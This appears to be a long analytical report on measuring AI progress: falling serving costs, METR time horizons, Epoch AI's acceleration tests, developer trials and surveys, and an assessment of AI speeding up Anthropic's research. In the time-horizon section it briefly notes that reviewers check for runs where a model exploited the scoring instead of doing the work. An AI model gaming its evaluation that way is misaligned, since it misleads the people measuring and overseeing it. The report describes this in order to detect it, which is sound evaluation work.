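### How companies make serving cheaper

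Companies can distil a large model into a smaller one. If the small model has a fifth as many active parameters and writes answers of the same length, it needs about a fifth of the FLOP. Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce active parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best deals at moderate and high prices, while dense models remained better value at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have been better trained.

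Quantisation stores parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 means a chip reads a quarter as much data for each token, which can make generation up to four times faster when memory is the bottleneck. Rounding introduces errors, so developers have to check that the model still performs well. *Photons = Tokens* attributes DeepSeek's low prices in January 2025, about a tenth of the prevailing rate, to aggressive quantisation and an efficient architecture.

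Batching spreads the cost of reading the parameters over many users. A dense model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 30 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 9 milliseconds to read the whole model and can generate about 110 tokens a second for one user. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $5. If the chip generates the next token for 50 users each time it reads the model, the cost falls to about 10 cents. The gain shrinks with long texts because the chip must also store and read a separate KV cache for each user.

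In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. If it accepts each token with probability p, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

tokens per pass. With p = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. A suitable acceptance rule leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise stand idle while the chip waits for memory, so it helps less when large batches already keep the chip busy.

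Companies rarely publish how much each technique saves, and the 3-fold estimate combines them all. It may also include some hardware gains, because rated performance per dollar omits much of the benefit of faster memory and faster links between chips.

### The rising cost of the top score

The best available score became more expensive to reach, even as older capabilities became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

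Some measured progress therefore came from spending more on each answer. Among the models that offered the best value for money, holding price fixed cut the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond by 48%. The reduction was smaller on AIME (15%) and SWE-bench Verified (19%), perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference. The evidence is weaker when only models that set record scores are counted. GPQA Diamond had just seven of these, and controlling for price did not change their trend.

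Redwood Research applied cost limits to a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubled about every three months, even under strict limits. However, models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make long tasks look less expensive than they are.

Costs at the frontier did not rise steadily in 2026. In July, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index at $2.75 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point less at $1.04. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 2.5 times as much per token. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored another 5 points higher at a lower price per token. Artificial Analysis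 has since replaced many of the index's tests, so its dollar figures don't form a continuous series. But the large cost gaps between models with similar scores mean that the cost of the top score depends heavily on which company holds it.

### More copies for the same research budget

A company that uses its own models for research pays the cost of running them rather than the list price, so falling margins don't reduce what it pays. The open-weight record suggests that this cost falls about 4.6-fold a year at a fixed level of ability, including hardware gains. The same budget would then run about 21 times as many copies after two years. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If a company's compute spending grew that fast and it spent a constant share on running AI researchers of fixed ability, the number it could run would grow about 18-fold a year.

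Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon run worldwide, assuming they use cheap models. A laboratory that needs its best model for research can run far fewer, and it gains little from the falling price of last year's abilities unless cheaper models can take over part of the work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure of how many AI workers a given amount of compute can support. In its model, the 3.2-fold estimate from open-weight prices gets half the weight, and three other efficiency measures get a sixth each.

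Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of generating attempts for reinforcement learning. A company can use the saving to train on more attempts or longer tasks. Rising costs at the frontier counteract this. Gundlach and colleagues found that testing some models on SWE-bench Verified already cost thousands of dollars, and they warn that expensive tests slow research by making it costlier to check whether a change has helped.

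## Capability measurements: whether progress has sped up

If gains in compute, software and reasoning are compounding faster than before, models' scores on capability tests should be rising faster too. Most benchmarks have too short a record to check this, but two measures cover a longer period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task each model can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both measures have risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as they did before.

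### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

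Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%.

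Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. It solves nine of the 15-minute tasks, seven of the one-hour tasks, three of the four-hour tasks and one of the 16-hour tasks. The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.76. For a success rate of 80%, β × log₂(h / t) must equal 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 34 minutes.

If the model solves one more of the 16-hour tasks, the 50% horizon rises to about 2 hours 20 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls to about 30 minutes because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

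*How to game the METR plot* objects that the logistic curve makes steady doubling almost automatic, since each newly solved task multiplies the horizon by some factor. The example partly supports this, but the curve doesn't determine how soon a model that solves the next task will appear, so it can't by itself determine whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

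### The scale of the ECI

The ECI uses the formula from Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper. It draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, and comparing them with time horizons is one way to interpret them. Among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At that rate, a developer whose models gain 15 points a year would double their 80% horizon every four months. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and the index itself gives no reason to prefer one description over the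 other.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they based this on only six models. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the recent trend was clearly faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, gives doubling times of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone.

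METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

Comparing individual models shows when the pace changed. The horizons below are METR's estimates, as listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

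| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easy range, yet the time horizon grew more slowly in that period than it did later.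 Correcting for the uneven scale would therefore make the later speedup look larger.

The human times are another source of error, but they affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and change the doubling time as well.

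Estimates for the newest models in each version of the chart are the least certain, because those models solve most of the tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the January forecast much too conservative and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly three hours, that interval allows a doubling time from about six weeks to seven months. Estimates for a few recent models can't show whether the trend has changed again.

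Progress over the same months looks less dramatic on the 80% horizon. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at 50% but on trend or slightly below it at 80%. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% chart showed stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

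### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

METR had warned since May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge, and in the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

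METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But the models are improving. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. These labels can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

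The tasks matter because AI research involves choosing what to test and judging arguments, both of which are hard to train with automatic rewards. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate practical ability, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. METR's fast doubling time describes work that a program can check. The only measure of progress in research judgment so far is a rough comparison of one year's models with the next.

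### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

An apparent curve in a chart may only reflect noise or a burst of releases. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by checking which curves best predicted later results. It applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the programming test WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line with a possible bend, and one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened continuously and ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because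 a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, and their conclusions held in all four.

The pair of lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models had. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not whether it was still accelerating.

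The two straight lines imply that the new pace will continue, while the hyperbola implies that each doubling will come sooner than the last. Many people expect time horizons to follow the hyperbola, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on Todd's article disagreed, pointing out that a junior developer who can build a major feature alone isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project. More results from long tasks could settle this, but METR's tasks have only recently become long enough.

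### How closely the break follows reasoning models

Epoch AI's preferred explanation fits the results, but reasoning wasn't the only change. Over the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute for each answer. The test can't separate the effects of these changes. The pair of lines also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date.

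The dates don't match perfectly either. Trends fitted by date put the speedup in early 2024, but OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1 until that September and the full model until December. With so few record-setting models, though, the estimated date of the speedup could easily be off by half a year.

OpenAI's pre-training record offers separate support. The perplexity of its base models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI had little text to test the models on, and changes to its tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. Since GPT-5.3, pre-training has improved quickly again, so reasoning training is no longer the only obvious source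 of OpenAI's gains.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Ord similarly argues that the gains reinforcement learning offers for little compute are running out. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but a trend fitted over several years would reveal one only after a delay.

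### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, the score rose from about 153 to 161. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives these scores, read from Anthropic's chart, and the company's estimates of how much the slope changed. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rose from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the yearly gain rose from 15.7 points to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Moving the starting point by one model changes the estimate this much because there was so little data.

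Mythos Preview looked less exceptional when compared with models from all companies. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's ECI, which Todd describes as on trend and perhaps slightly too high. A commenter explained that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic had been behind the leading models on the ECI and could have made an unusually large gain by catching up.

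Todd thought the most likely explanations were that the result was a fluke or a case of catching up, or that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Such an increase in size brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every two months. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

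METR's tests could not settle the matter. Extrapolations from Anthropic's index gave Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 40 or 87 hours, but the longest task in METR's set at the time took 30. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a measured horizon of roughly 16 hours, at the limit of what METR could measure. Todd had expected an 80% horizon of about six hours, and Naam puts the result at four. Opus 4.6 had managed about one hour, so even four hours is far more than two months of the normal trend would produce.

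The case for a lasting change depends on later models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results of Anthropic's public models alone, but not those of its unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, with the unreleased models included, Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

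### Task lengths in real work

Naam argued in November 2026 that these charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites how often AI agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI and Google researchers gave them in their work. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam corrected OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

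METR's documentation explains part of the difference in level. METR measures human completion times using people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code may finish the same task much sooner. Naam mentions estimates that this alone could make a tenfold difference. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. These factors don't explain why horizons in real work would grow more slowly.

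Two OpenAI posts contain some of the numbers needed to check that claim. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents succeeded on their own.

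| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could handle at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

A logistic curve through the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. Extended to 80%, the same curves give a horizon that hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, the results suggest that Naam is right about work that must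 be reliable, but that his conclusion doesn't extend to work where a 50% success rate is useful.

Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could also hide some progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly give agents higher-level and longer tasks, and a harder mix lowers the average success rate even if the agents improve. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Google has published data for only one period, so its figures can't show a trend.

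If time horizons on real work followed METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only five doublings, or about 18 months. The delay would be about two years at the five-month doubling time suggested by OpenAI's 50% figures, and closer to eight years if reliable horizons are growing as slowly as the 80% figures suggest. Naam's evidence about growth therefore matters more for forecasts than the size of the present gap, but that evidence covers only a few months at one company.

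### What slower growth in compute would do

*METR Time Horizons* reports that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found that training compute and time horizons had historically grown at about the same rate, three- to fourfold a year. Limits on chips, money and the length of training runs may slow the growth of compute, and the finding suggests that time horizons would then grow more slowly too.

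On recent figures, training compute grows about fivefold a year and horizons tenfold, so horizons rise roughly as compute to the power 1.43. As a rough illustration, the table assumes this relation holds and shows how long it would take to go from a horizon of 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in horizon | Doubling time | 16 to 160 hours |
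|---|---|---|---|
| ×5 | ×10 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| ×3.6 | ×6.3 | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| ×2 | ×2.7 | 8.4 months | 28 months |

If the older one-to-one relation holds and compute only doubles each year, the same increase would take 40 months. These figures all attribute growth in horizons entirely to compute, even the part that came from better software. That is reasonable if researchers need ever more compute to find better methods, but otherwise the figures are too pessimistic. *METR Time Horizons* supports the view that they are too pessimistic, because horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 even though compute growth did not speed up. But if the speedup came from scaling reinforcement learning up from almost nothing, developers can't repeat it, and the older relation may be the better guide.

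A month-long horizon would also be harder to interpret than an hour-long one. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects require people to work with others. Different reasonable choices of month-long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends.

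## Trials, surveys and company records: whether AI speeds up AI research

Benchmark scores can rise faster because developers buy more compute or discover a new training method, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Measuring AI's contribution requires an estimate of how fast the same people would have worked without it. Randomised trials are the best way to get one, but METR's trials covered open-source software projects, not AI research. Surveys, measures of code output and internal company data come closer to AI research but are harder to interpret.

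### METR's two trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. Random assignment prevented developers from choosing AI for the tasks that suit it, which would have made its effect look larger than it is. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

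METR found a likely reason when it ran an AI agent on some of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review, so a developer using it would still have had to repair it.

The follow-up, which METR (2026) published in February, began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

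| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer who needs 18% less time works about 1.2 times as fast. At the favourable end of the interval, a 38% reduction in time, the developer would work 1.6 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that AI saved any time.

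METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the trial shows no saving.

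METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. Some also wrote more or fewer tests and documents when they used AI, so tasks that took the same time with and without it didn't always produce work of the same quality.

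These problems will get worse as AI improves, because participants will give up more by working without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks that participants can't choose, and trials that randomly assign each person to use AI for everything or nothing. The existing trials provide fairly good evidence that early-2025 tools did not make experienced developers much faster on projects like these, but almost no evidence about the models of late 2026.

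### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover people who would not agree to work without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

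The difference arises because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. That is a large gain in speed, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may hardly benefit the project. METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress, although respondents find it harder to estimate.

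The median respondent retrospectively estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and it found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the trial participants overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and survey respondents may have made a similar mistake. METR's employees, who knew about that error, reported smaller gains than any other group.

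METR also examined seven people who said on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. Two had published some of the results, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample is also biased, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 4x from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that this is literally true. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Such a gain, called a serial speedup, is worth more than having four times as many employees, because a larger team has to divide and coordinate its work.

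### From eight times the code to a researcher speedup

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to calculate the gain this figure implies, but he describes the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

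Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked, so eight times the code gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.83.

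The formula assumes that researchers don't change how they divide their time. They might instead spend less time coding, because AI helps them get all the code they need sooner, or more time, because each hour of coding now produces more. Kwa tested both possibilities by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can replace other work.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher speedup |
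|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Because the amount of code is known, the researcher speedup barely depends on how well code replaces other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers spend little time coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much, and they gain many hours for everything else. If code replaces other work well, they have moved most of their time into coding, so their coding speed must have risen less. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

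The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa is unsure about but doesn't vary. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

AI-written code may also be longer or less useful than the code it replaces. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 puts the true increase in Anthropic's code at 4.4 times. If AI also helps less with important code than with routine code, the speedup falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy. Kwa has seen METR colleagues build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a whole statistical method for a single check.

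Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then reached 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, though newer models don't seem to write much wordier code. AI probably also helps with tasks other than coding. If it makes them 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

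Making researchers 2.5 times as fast speeds up research by less than that, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the research speedup equals the labour speedup raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a labour speedup of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes a labour speedup of 3.5. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside assessment, gives much lower figures, with an engineering speedup of 1.6 and an overall progress speedup of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is one part of research labour, and progress also depends on larger training runs and more data.

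### Efficiency gains that AI systems found

Specific improvements are easier to verify than estimates of productivity. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to run one matrix operation 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

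Gemini thus helped speed up the training of Gemini, but the gain was small because the operation took only about a twentieth of the training time. If software makes training ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, a 1% gain equals about a day and a half of normal progress. AI systems would have to find hundreds of such improvements a year to account for most of that progress.

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Real training runs have much less room for improvement. A run that already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast unless the new code also needs less arithmetic. The test shows that Claude has become much better at a task engineers used to do,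 but its speedups don't imply equally large cuts in Anthropic's training costs.

All these tasks have automatic scores, and Anthropic wrote in April that AI's help was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and growth in spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

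The main public figure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

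The interval reflects only statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

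METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. If it is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.24 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the speedup in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then.

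Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions still matter less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

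### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

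METR's conclusion is more credible than an outside reading of the same chart because METR had access to the redacted evidence, but that evidence was inconclusive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Reasoning training, rather than AI assistance, could also explain the public data. After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the two leading companies on the ordinary ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, possibly because large-scale reasoning training arrived there later.

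This is a serious objection because OpenAI's doubling came before coding agents were good enough to explain it. It also fits METR's observations that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the comparison with all developers gives a smaller speedup. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning while the total keeps growing at the same rate. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute, but this information isn't public.

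Model size may explain another part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. A one-time jump can't explain the newest unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9.

AECI also consists mainly of checkable tasks, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. But METR warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months.

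The speedup is therefore better established than its cause. On nearly every reading of the data, Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, though the pace may have increased by much less than a factor of two. The claim that AI caused most of the speedup depends on METR's judgment of evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic can examine.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

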